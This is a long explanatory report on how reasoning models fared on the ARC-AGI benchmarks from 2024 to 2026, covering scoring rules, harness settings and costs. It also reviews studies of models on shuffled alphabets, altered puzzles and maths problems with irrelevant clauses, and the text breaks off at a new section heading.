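On 20 December 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced results for an early version of the reasoning model o3, later called o3-preview. ARC Prize had tested it on 400 public puzzles and 100 "semi-private" ones, which it keeps off the web but has to send to a company's servers to test its models. At OpenAI's request, ARC Prize ran the model with two different amounts of computation.

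| | 6 attempts per puzzle | 1,024 attempts per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Score on semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Estimated cost per semi-private puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per semi-private puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

As Mitchell understood it, the system made its attempts independently and submitted the most common answer. If a model gets a puzzle right in 40% of attempts and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common one after enough attempts. At the higher computing level, the system used about 172 times as much computing and scored 12 percentage points higher. The token counts that ARC Prize published work out to about 55,000 tokens per attempt at both levels, so the extra computing went into more attempts rather than longer ones.

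ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, so o3-preview cost roughly five times as much as a person at the lower level and 900 times as much at the higher one. Whether it solved puzzles as well as people depends on which people it is compared with. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the original hidden puzzles. Online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, though at least one of the ten workers assigned to each puzzle solved it in 99% of cases. On those public puzzles, o3-preview did better than the average worker even at the lower level.

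### Training on ARC puzzles

OpenAI said it had trained o3-preview on 75% of ARC's public training set (300 of the 400 puzzles) but gave no further details. Mitchell wondered whether the model would have done as well without this training. ARC Prize had the same question and had not yet tested a version without it.

Memorised answers can't explain much of the score, because the hidden puzzles had different rules. The model did only four to seven points better on the public evaluation puzzles, which had been online for years, than on the hidden ones. But practice could still have taught it how the grids work and what sorts of rule to expect.

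OpenAI said it had not trained the version of o3 released in April 2025 directly on ARC, though the model had probably been exposed to some of the puzzles because they are on the web. In *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize reported that this version scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles at low effort and 53% at medium effort. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize gave no official score for that setting.

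The released o3 was a different model from the one that scored 75.7%, with less computing available and further training for chat and other products. The fall to 53% therefore doesn't measure the effect of ARC training. Still, a model without direct ARC training scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o, so such training cannot account for the whole improvement.

### Heavy computing

Mitchell at first called the 1,024-attempt result "brute-force compute". She withdrew the term because a brute-force program tries possibilities blindly, while o3's language model guides each attempt toward plausible ideas. She still thought that using this much computation went against the purpose of ARC.

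Chollet had already argued, when he announced the results, that spending more on GPT-4 could not have produced them. That seems right about the 75.7% score, but Greenblatt's experiment had already shown that more computing at answer time could take an older model much of the way there. The result at the lower computing level also answers the objection better than the result at the higher one, because it used only six attempts per puzzle. At $26, that is expensive for a small puzzle but far from an exhaustive search.

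How o3 used its computing was unclear. Chollet guessed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning, perhaps with a second model to judge them. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought it might be one language model writing out a single chain. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence leaves out computing, so it does not settle how much o3's cost matters.

### Grid size

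A different objection is that the earlier failures reflected difficulty perceiving large grids, not difficulty reasoning. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar sorted the public puzzles by the total number of squares in their examples. Models before o3 were good at the smallest puzzles but struggled with those above about 512 squares. For o3 the limit was nearer 4,096. People's success did not depend on grid size. Most ARC puzzles have around 1,000 squares, so a model that learns to handle puzzles of that size can suddenly solve many more of them, even if it is no better at finding rules.

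Bober-Irizar also took 39 puzzles that o1-mini, a small reasoning model, had solved on its first try. He enlarged them by duplicating every row and column, so that each square became a block of four. The rules stayed nearly the same, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged puzzles. In several of its failures, o3 seemed to use the right approach but left out a row or produced a grid of the wrong size.

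This evidence suggests that ARC scores understated what models before o3 could do and exaggerated how much o3 had improved. It also weakens the argument that GPT-4o's 5% score showed that it could not adapt to anything new. Xu and colleagues had found a similar problem with vertical lines in 2023. But Bober-Irizar could not run the enlargement test on o3, and he did not give the enlarged puzzles to people.

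### How ARC-AGI-2 was harder

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new benchmark kept the coloured grids and solved examples, but each puzzle combined several rules, often with symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. In an invented example, a key in the corner might show that shapes with one hole become red and shapes with two holes become blue. The solver would have to count the holes in each shape, look up its colour, and sort the recoloured shapes by size. People took about 300 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with about 30 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-1.

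More than 400 people with no special training tried the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, concludes that people can solve all of them, in the sense that about nine or ten people tried each puzzle and at least two of them solved it within two guesses. A typical person would not necessarily solve every puzzle, so an AI system can beat the average person with a score well below 100%.

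Before the release, Chollet had said that ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score to under 30%, even with heavy computing. The released o3 got 2.9% at medium effort. Other systems improved quickly during 2025:

| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | April 2025 | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| NVARC, winner of the offline competition | November 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
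| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | Late 2025 | 54% | About $30 |
| GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's software | December 2025 | 75%, on public puzzles | Under $8 |

ARC Prize's review of the year (2025) attributed much of the progress to what it called refinement loops. In these, a program prompts the model for a rule, tests the rule on the solved examples, returns the errors and prompts for a better version. The startup Poetiq built such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro and raised the model's score from 31% to 54%, at nearly forty times the cost. Poetiq's 75% with GPT-5.2 came from public puzzles, so it is not directly comparable with the other scores. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) described that result as well beyond human level.

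*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December 2026 that four teams had passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% and won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize (Faisal, 2026; EconoTimes, 2026). All these systems ran offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which reached 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard in twelve hours on four graphics processors. It had several agents write and test programs separately, much as Greenblatt had done with GPT-4o, then had another agent inspect and revise their answers.

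### Did models learn the puzzle format?

ARC Prize suspects that training on ARC-style puzzles helped raise these scores. Its test prompt for Gemini 3 Deep Think gave the grids as digits and mentioned neither ARC nor the colour each digit stands for. Yet the model wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colours, so it had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC data.

This could happen without anyone leaking the hidden puzzles. A company could have a model invent new ARC-style puzzles and solve them, use a program to check the answers, and train the model on the working that led to correct answers. After millions of rounds, few kinds of rule in the hidden set would be new to the model. ARC Prize could not tell whether any company had done this on purpose or how much it had helped. In Chollet's formula, such practice increases E, the experience a system needed, so the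 same score shows less intelligence.

Some very small networks also do better on ARC than we might expect if it required general intelligence. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, far fewer than large language models have, and solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters and trains from scratch on each puzzle as it solves it, solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1. These networks cannot hold a conversation or write software, so even a fairly good ARC score is little evidence of what else a system can do.

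### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

On 25 March 2026 ARC Prize replaced the grid puzzles with games. Its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. A player has to try things, see what changes, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo command and a click on a chosen square. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The first level is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to copy a pattern shown in the corner, but nothing on the screen explains that.

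The designers again limited themselves to core knowledge and banned letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys. They made 25 public games for demonstration and 110 hidden ones. They made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different in kind, in response to suspected overfitting on the earlier versions.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that 486 members of the public tried candidate games at a centre in San Francisco, with ten people on each game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first encounter with it. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

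### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

Finishing a level is not enough for full marks, because the score also depends on the number of actions. ARC Prize wanted to penalise programs that stumble on a solution by trying everything. For each level, it ranks the people who finished by how many actions they took and uses roughly the middle one as the human baseline. With h for that baseline and a for the AI's own count:

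level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. (The paper's printed formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the text gives 115% as the maximum.)

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Here is an invented game with three levels:

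| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | Not finished | 0 | 3 |

The game score is (1 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0) ÷ 6, or 38%. The AI finished only levels with a combined weight of 3 out of 6, so it could not have scored more than 50%, however few actions it took. The benchmark score is the average of the scores for all games.

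The launch announcement reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the best AI systems, but most people would not score 100%. The human baseline for a level includes only testers who finished it, so those who gave up don't lower it. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%. A model that scored 60% would therefore outscore the average tester, at least on comparable games.

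### From below 1% to 30%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. These were the best reasoning models of the time, and some of their predecessors had done well on ARC-AGI-2. In a 2025 preview contest, a much simpler program had scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen, so it could explore more efficiently than by choosing actions at random.

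The next models did no better. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, and examined 160 of their replays and reasoning records. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 identified within six moves that one action turned the bucket and another dipped it, but it never combined them into a plan. Both models also mistook new games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris or Frogger. In another game, Opus 4.7 beat the first level in 37 actions while working from the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The first level was forgiving enough for that to work, but the error mattered on the second level, and the model never corrected it.

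By late July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score puzzled OpenAI, because the model had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's researchers looked at the replays and concluded that the harness caused much of the problem.

### What the two harnesses do

A harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and may use. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. One picture of the game takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the record held at most about 42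 pictures.

A person in the same position would have to work out the game again at every turn from a short note and the most recent screens. OpenAI's products instead keep the private reasoning from one step to the next, and they summarise long conversations (called compaction) rather than cutting off the beginning. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the public games are easier than the hidden ones used for official scores.

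ARC Prize had good reasons to use a plain harness. Testing every company's models under the same conditions makes scores easier to compare, and a carefully designed harness can contain much of the solution. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University had built a harness around three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another public game, but left it at 0% on a different one. Because the score depended so heavily on the choice of game, it reflects the harness more than the model.

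Keeping a model's reasoning is a different kind of help, because it gives the model no hints about the games. Chollet accepted this distinction. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. In its Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

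### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives its results on the 55 semi-private games, with the total cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
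| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The table suggests that Astra could already work out the games and that memory was its main problem in the Standard harness. Extra effort helped a lot in that harness but made almost no difference once the model could build on its earlier work. Even with effort set to "none", when there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, the Provider Adapter raised the score by more than 60 points. Compaction may therefore matter at least as much as the preserved reasoning.

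The Standard score is more useful for comparing different companies' models, but the Provider Adapter score is a fairer measure of whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game, because human testers could also remember what they had been thinking. ARC Prize still holds that a future general intelligence should manage with the plain harness.

Unlike earlier models, Astra wrote its notes in a compact shorthand that it invented for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. The notes recorded where things were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had often identified what an action did without turning it into a rule.

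### Fewer actions than people

Before the launch, ARC Prize thought that even an AI able to finish a game might need substantially more exploration than a person, so people would still need fewer actions.

That expectation did not hold for Astra. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize reported that the expectation still holds for brute-force programs. Leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it, and once they understand it, they generally need about as many actions as people.

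Comparing action counts leaves out differences in thinking time, incentives and cost. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time before each one. Human testers had about 20 minutes per game and earned a $5 bonus for solving it, but nothing extra for using fewer moves. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. But ARC Prize had chosen actions as its measure before it saw the result, because they show how much experience a player needs. That is close to E in Chollet's formula, and by that measure Astra learned the games more efficiently than the people did.

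### Scores in December 2026 and the next version

Three months later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% with the Provider Adapter, as Faisal reported, and it scored 70.3% in the Standard harness. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% in the Standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2%.

Smaller systems also improved. Tufa Labs won the offline ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56% on hidden games. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, using an openly available model on a single graphics processor. Its agents try a few actions at a time and record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files they can still read after the earlier conversation is gone. Such systems are built for the competition, so their scores are weaker evidence of general ability than those of a commercial model with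 its ordinary settings. But the results support OpenAI's view that a model needs a good record of what it has already learned.

ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

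## 2024 to 2026: reasoning models on altered alphabets and changed rules

Without code, GPT-4 solved about a fifth of the letter-string puzzles in a shuffled alphabet. Two years later, a reasoning model solved nearly all of them. Researchers have also tested reasoning models on rare ciphers, unusual number bases, false premises, reworded riddles and school maths problems with a misleading clause added. The results vary much more than the ARC scores.

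### Shuffled alphabets in 2026

*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, by Ryan Long, Wenrui Xu and Keshab Parhi of the University of Minnesota, appeared in 2026. They used the puzzles from Webb and colleagues' reply to their critics, with six kinds of change and steps of one or two letters. Each model answered 100 puzzles for every kind of change at each step size, or 1,200 in all. These are the percentages solved:

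| Model | Developer | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | OpenAI | 99.17 | 97.33 |
| Kimi-K3 | Moonshot AI | 90.50 | 85.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 80.67 | 76.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 64.33 | 62.67 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | 58.67 | 29.50 |

On two-letter steps, four of the five models beat the human score of 51.5% that Long and colleagues take from Webb's study. They quote no human score for one-letter steps, but people in Lewis and Mitchell's experiments solved 75% of similar puzzles. That would put Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3 below people, although the alphabets and participants were different.

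GPT-4 had needed to run code to do well on these puzzles. Long and colleagues describe no tools for the new models and contrast their set-up with the earlier one that used code, so GPT-5.4 seems to have solved the puzzles by writing text alone. This doesn't settle the old argument about counting, because a reasoning model can write a number beside each letter in its working, which serves much the same purpose as GPT-4's program.

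Most of the models had particular trouble repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. With two-letter steps, Kimi-K3 solved 48% of these puzzles, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. Repair puzzles accounted for 52 of Kimi-K3's 88 mistakes at that step size. Some of the answers marked wrong may have followed another valid rule, as most of GPT-4's did. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer and did not check which errors fit another rule. GPT-5.4 scored at least 93% on every type of puzzle, including extending a sequence by two-letter steps, which GPT-4 with code had managed once in ten tries.

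The study tested the models on one shuffled alphabet but not on the ordinary one, so it did not measure the gap in scores between the two. GPT-5.4 made so few mistakes that its gap can't be more than about three points. GLM-5.3's gap is unknown, because it might also do badly with two-letter steps in the ordinary alphabet. The puzzles are also older than the models, which may have seen some of them in training. Testing a second, newly shuffled alphabet would have been an easy way to check for this.

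The models also used different amounts of computing. GPT-5.4 ran at high effort, while the others ran at their providers' default settings. At low effort, GPT-5.4 scored 89% on one-letter steps, slightly below Kimi-K3, so the ranking depends partly on settings. More time did not guarantee a higher score, however. GLM-5.3 took about 64 seconds per puzzle, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4 at high effort, and scored lowest.

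### Common and rare tasks for o1

In their 2023 study, McCoy's group found that GPT-4 did better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer was a likely piece of text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of that study with o1-preview, an early version of o1.

At first, o1 seemed to do no better on common tasks than on rare ones. It scored 100% at joining the first letters of words and 99.9% at joining the second letters, a task GPT-4 had almost always failed. It also did about equally well on the common and rare versions of four other tasks. Because near-perfect scores can hide a difference, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder.

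In one test, o1 had to sort words that all began with "i", which forced it to compare later letters. It now did substantially better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order. In the other test, it decoded ciphers with a shift of 13, which is common online, or 12, which is rare. It did about equally well on both shifts when the hidden sentence was likely, but better on 13 when the sentence was less likely.

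The cipher result has another possible explanation. Since the alphabet has 26 letters, moving a letter 13 places forwards or backwards gives the same letter. A model that shifts letters in the wrong direction will still decode a shift of 13 correctly but get a shift of 12 wrong. The sorting result doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that rare tasks were still harder for o1.

o1's advantage on likely answers was easier to see. It decoded 47% of the least likely sentences and 92% of the most likely ones. It also did better with likely answers when it reversed lists of words, decoded Pig Latin, or swapped certain words in a sentence with the words before them.

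OpenAI kept o1's working hidden but reported its length. o1 wrote far more for rare ciphers and second letters than for the common versions, though its accuracy was nearly the same. On the other three pairs of tasks, the lengths were almost identical. A person would also slow down on an unfamiliar task such as adding in base 9, so longer working is much weaker evidence of a missing ability than a wrong answer would be.

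McCoy and colleagues thought o1 had probably been trained a good deal on predicting text, as well as on reasoning. A preference for likely text could affect each step the model writes, or its choice between lines of reasoning. As one remedy, they suggested handing part of the work to ordinary program code, which has no such preference.

### Number bases, altered software and false premises

*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to re-running Wu and colleagues' arithmetic test on reasoning models, but its results are hard to compare with the original ones. Yang, Yang and colleagues used 6,000 of the sums with a changed number base, but recast each as a problem about causes and effects. They gave the model the correct diagram of causes and the changed condition, then scored its prediction of the outcome. GPT-5 scored 82.7,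 OpenAI's smaller o4-mini 80.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.4.

These are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. They can't be compared with GPT-4's 39% accuracy in base 9, and Yang and colleagues give no matching score for base 10. Llama 4 Maverick, which is not a reasoning model, scored 70.6, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is odd if the scores mainly reflect skill at adding. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5 adds as well in base 9 as in base 10.

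*CTE-Bench* (2026) includes a smaller but cleaner comparison. The benchmark tests whether models can predict how simulated software will behave after a change to its code, including changes with delayed effects. DeepSeek V4-Flash completed part of the test twice, once with reasoning off and once with it on. With reasoning on, it correctly predicted 29 of the 37 steps where a delayed change took effect (78.4%), up from 20 (54.1%). Because the same model took the test both times, a larger network or newer training data can't explain the improvement. The gain is only nine steps, though, and *CTE-Bench* presents the result as a preliminary check.

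Early and small reasoning models had more trouble with premises that contradict common knowledge. Joishy and colleagues tested eleven models, including OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini and a version of Llama that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Every model did worse when the premises were false in the real world, even though it was told to rely only on the premises.

Negation widened the gap between believable and unbelievable versions of an argument, but greater length did not, so the models were not simply losing track. An invented example is: "Either all cats are Siamese or all birds are fish. Not all birds are fish. Therefore all cats are Siamese." The conclusion follows, but anyone who knows about cats will be tempted to reject it. On arguments of this form, "A or B; not A; therefore B", the gap was more than 30 percentage points.

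Joishy and colleagues then asked the models whether a statement was believable before asking, in a separate prompt, whether the conclusion followed. This cut the average gap from 14 points to 7. Asking both questions in one prompt did not help. The models could evidently do more of the logic than their original scores suggested, but their knowledge of the world interfered.

Reinforcement learning does not automatically fix this. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports on two small models trained with it. When the premises contradicted known facts, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the one with 3 billion. Both tended to repeat the fact they had learned instead of applying the premise. They are far smaller than the leading models, so their results are a poor guide to how GPT-5 would do.

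### Familiar puzzles with a different answer

The solver of an altered famous puzzle usually has to notice the change as well as deal with it, whereas a prompt about base 9 or a shuffled alphabet states what has changed.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) is a set of 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions, which need the same kind of reasoning but have different details and answers. Eleven leading models solved the originals almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions. They often gave the original puzzle's answer, or an explanation that fitted only the original.

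*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) describes a test of nine models on questions that sound like riddles but have plain answers. An invented example is "I have four legs, I bark, and I sleep in a kennel. What am I?", where the answer is simply a dog. The models treated 49.7% of these questions as if they had a trick, compared with 82.7% of genuine riddles. This may partly be a sensible guess about what the questioner wants, since people also expect a trick when a question sounds like a riddle.

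*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) compares several generations of OpenAI's models on school maths. On standard problems, the share of acceptable answers rose from around 80% for GPT-3.5 to around 98% for GPT-5. On problems where the obvious calculation ignores something about the real situation, or where the question makes no sense, it rose from 51% to 80%. The gap shrank from about 29 points to 18.

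A model that solves ordinary math problems may still fail to recognize a nonsensical one, such as the classic problem that lists the animals on a ship and asks for the captain's age. The reasoning model o3 gave an acceptable answer in all 240 of its attempts at one set of ordinary school problems, but it also produced a "solution" to 29% of the nonsensical ones. It pointed out what was wrong with only some of the rest.

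### Irrelevant information in maths problems

The most widely repeated result of this kind comes from Apple, and Mitchell was still citing this line of work in June 2026. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 grade-school maths problems. They turned each problem into a template and filled it in 50 times with new names and numbers. In another version, they added a clause to the problems that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer.

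In one such problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and a small Llama model subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved by OpenAI's models and by Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model.

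| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers made little difference to the strongest models' scores. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and o1-preview's by 15. The often-quoted drop of "up to 65%" was Phi-3-mini's.

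Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the language models of the time were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to copy reasoning steps from their training data. Part of their evidence came from giving problems new names and numbers, and that part has not held up well. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 downloadable models from the original 25 and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in half of those cases.

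A hundred original problems are too few to detect small changes reliably. If a model scores 87% on them, its true ability could easily be six or seven points higher or lower. Testing many models on the same hundred problems does not remove this uncertainty, because if those problems are slightly easy, every model will seem to get worse on the new ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, which they reject, but a lack of significance doesn't prove that the drops were zero.

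Długosz and colleagues left out the irrelevant clauses, which had caused by far the largest drops. Apple never released the problems with these clauses, so anyone repeating the test has to write new ones. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.6 wrote the clauses, and 945 were usable. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in Apple's study.

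GPT-5.5 then judged whether a reasonable reader might think each clause mattered, and only 117 clauses passed as irrelevant. In one of these, Luis had taken three unpaid days off in February, but the problem asked about a later total. In a rejected clause, some items had been on sale for €12 last month, which gave the reader two prices to choose from. On the 117 that passed, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from no loss. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* therefore attributes the large drops to ambiguous questions. A reader may reasonably assume that a detail in a question is meant to be used.

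One of Apple's published examples supports this. The question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models left out the donated items, and a careful student might do the same. o1-preview's error on another example is harder to excuse. The task was to work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given their current prices and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

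Ambiguity also doesn't fully explain how the smallest models behaved. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed some models eight solved problems in which the right answer ignored the extra clause. Those examples should have shown a reasonable reader how to treat the extra clause in the next problem, but a small Llama model did no better and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse.

The LessWrong rerun also has a weakness, because a language model, GPT-5.5, decided which clauses were ambiguous. If the same clauses mislead GPT-5.5 and the models under test, GPT-5.5 may call them ambiguous and remove the problems that would reveal the flaw. Claude Opus also sorted the clauses and kept 36%, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%. With Opus's selection, the drops were still indistinguishable from zero, but Opus was one of the models under test.

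The version of GPT-4o in the rerun dates from the time of Apple's study, and its score also barely fell on the clauses that passed. So the rerun is better evidence that the choice of clauses matters than that models have improved since 2024. Neither study tested the clauses on people, which is the obvious way to find out which ones are misleading.

### What goes wrong inside a model

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 non-reasoning model. They wrote their own irrelevant clauses and had people check them.

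One ordinary problem says that Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers found that the network handles such a problem in four stages, each in its own range of layers:

1. It drops details of the story, such as Janet and the ducks.
2. It plans the operations, which here means subtracting twice and then multiplying.
3. It fills in the numbers, giving (16 − 3 − 4) × 2.
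4. It calculates the answer, 18.

To locate the planning stage, the researchers took pairs of problems in which one needed an extra operation. They copied the model's internal activity from one problem into the other, one layer at a time, to see at which layers this changed what the model did next. Using the same method, they found that irrelevant clauses disrupt the planning stage.

A small set of attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between words, carried the irrelevant clause into the plan. Some of these heads pushed the model toward the wrong plan, and others pushed against it. When Qu and Gomes strengthened the second group, the model solved about half of the problems it had previously failed. When they disabled either group, the model failed most of the problems it normally solved.

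This is better evidence about causes than a test score. It supports Apple's report of a real weakness but not the broader conclusion that such models only imitate reasoning, since this model had an orderly method with one unreliable stage. Ambiguity could still be a cause, because strengthening those heads might only make the model more likely to ignore a clause that could be read either way.

Small reasoning models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *DAGGER* (2026) reports tests on maths problems in Bangla with distracting information added. The score of Qwen 2.5 3B, a non-reasoning model, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set. The reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points and wrote about five times as much as the others. The most damaging distractions were quantities that belonged to someone or something else in the story, which are more clearly irrelevant than the donated muffins.

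### How much of the gap is left

For GPT-5.4, the gap on letter strings has nearly closed. This makes it hard to extend Wu and colleagues' explanation to current models, because a model that had only learned procedures tied to the ordinary alphabet should not get 97% right in a shuffled one. The explanation may still fit weaker models, but the new letter-string scores can't show this without corresponding scores in the ordinary alphabet.

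McCoy's explanation has held up better, at least for o1. Training the model to reason raised its scores on rare tasks, as his group expected, but it still favored likely answers. These results come from o1-preview, which is more than two years old, so they may not hold for current models.

Elsewhere the gap has narrowed or moved. Strong reasoning models can usually follow an unfamiliar rule when the prompt spells it out. They are less reliable when a question looks like a familiar one and they have to notice the difference themselves. The evidence suggests that Opus 4.6 loses little or no accuracy when a question includes a plainly irrelevant clause, but loses a lot when the clause's relevance is debatable. Anthropic has since released several stronger models. Small reasoning models still lose accuracy when questions contain distracting details or false premises.

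Base-9 addition, the best-known example from 2023, remains the least certain case. Giving a current model Wu and colleagues' original sums in base 9 and base 10, and marking each answer right or wrong, would show whether the model has the general method that GPT-4 seemed to lack.

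## 2025 to 2026: correct answers from unintended rules

A right answer to a puzzle does not show which rule the model used. In 2025 and 2026, Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute published two studies of this problem. In one, the researchers had reasoning models state the rule behind each answer. In the other, they tested whether models could use a single rule in five different ways.

### Performance and competence

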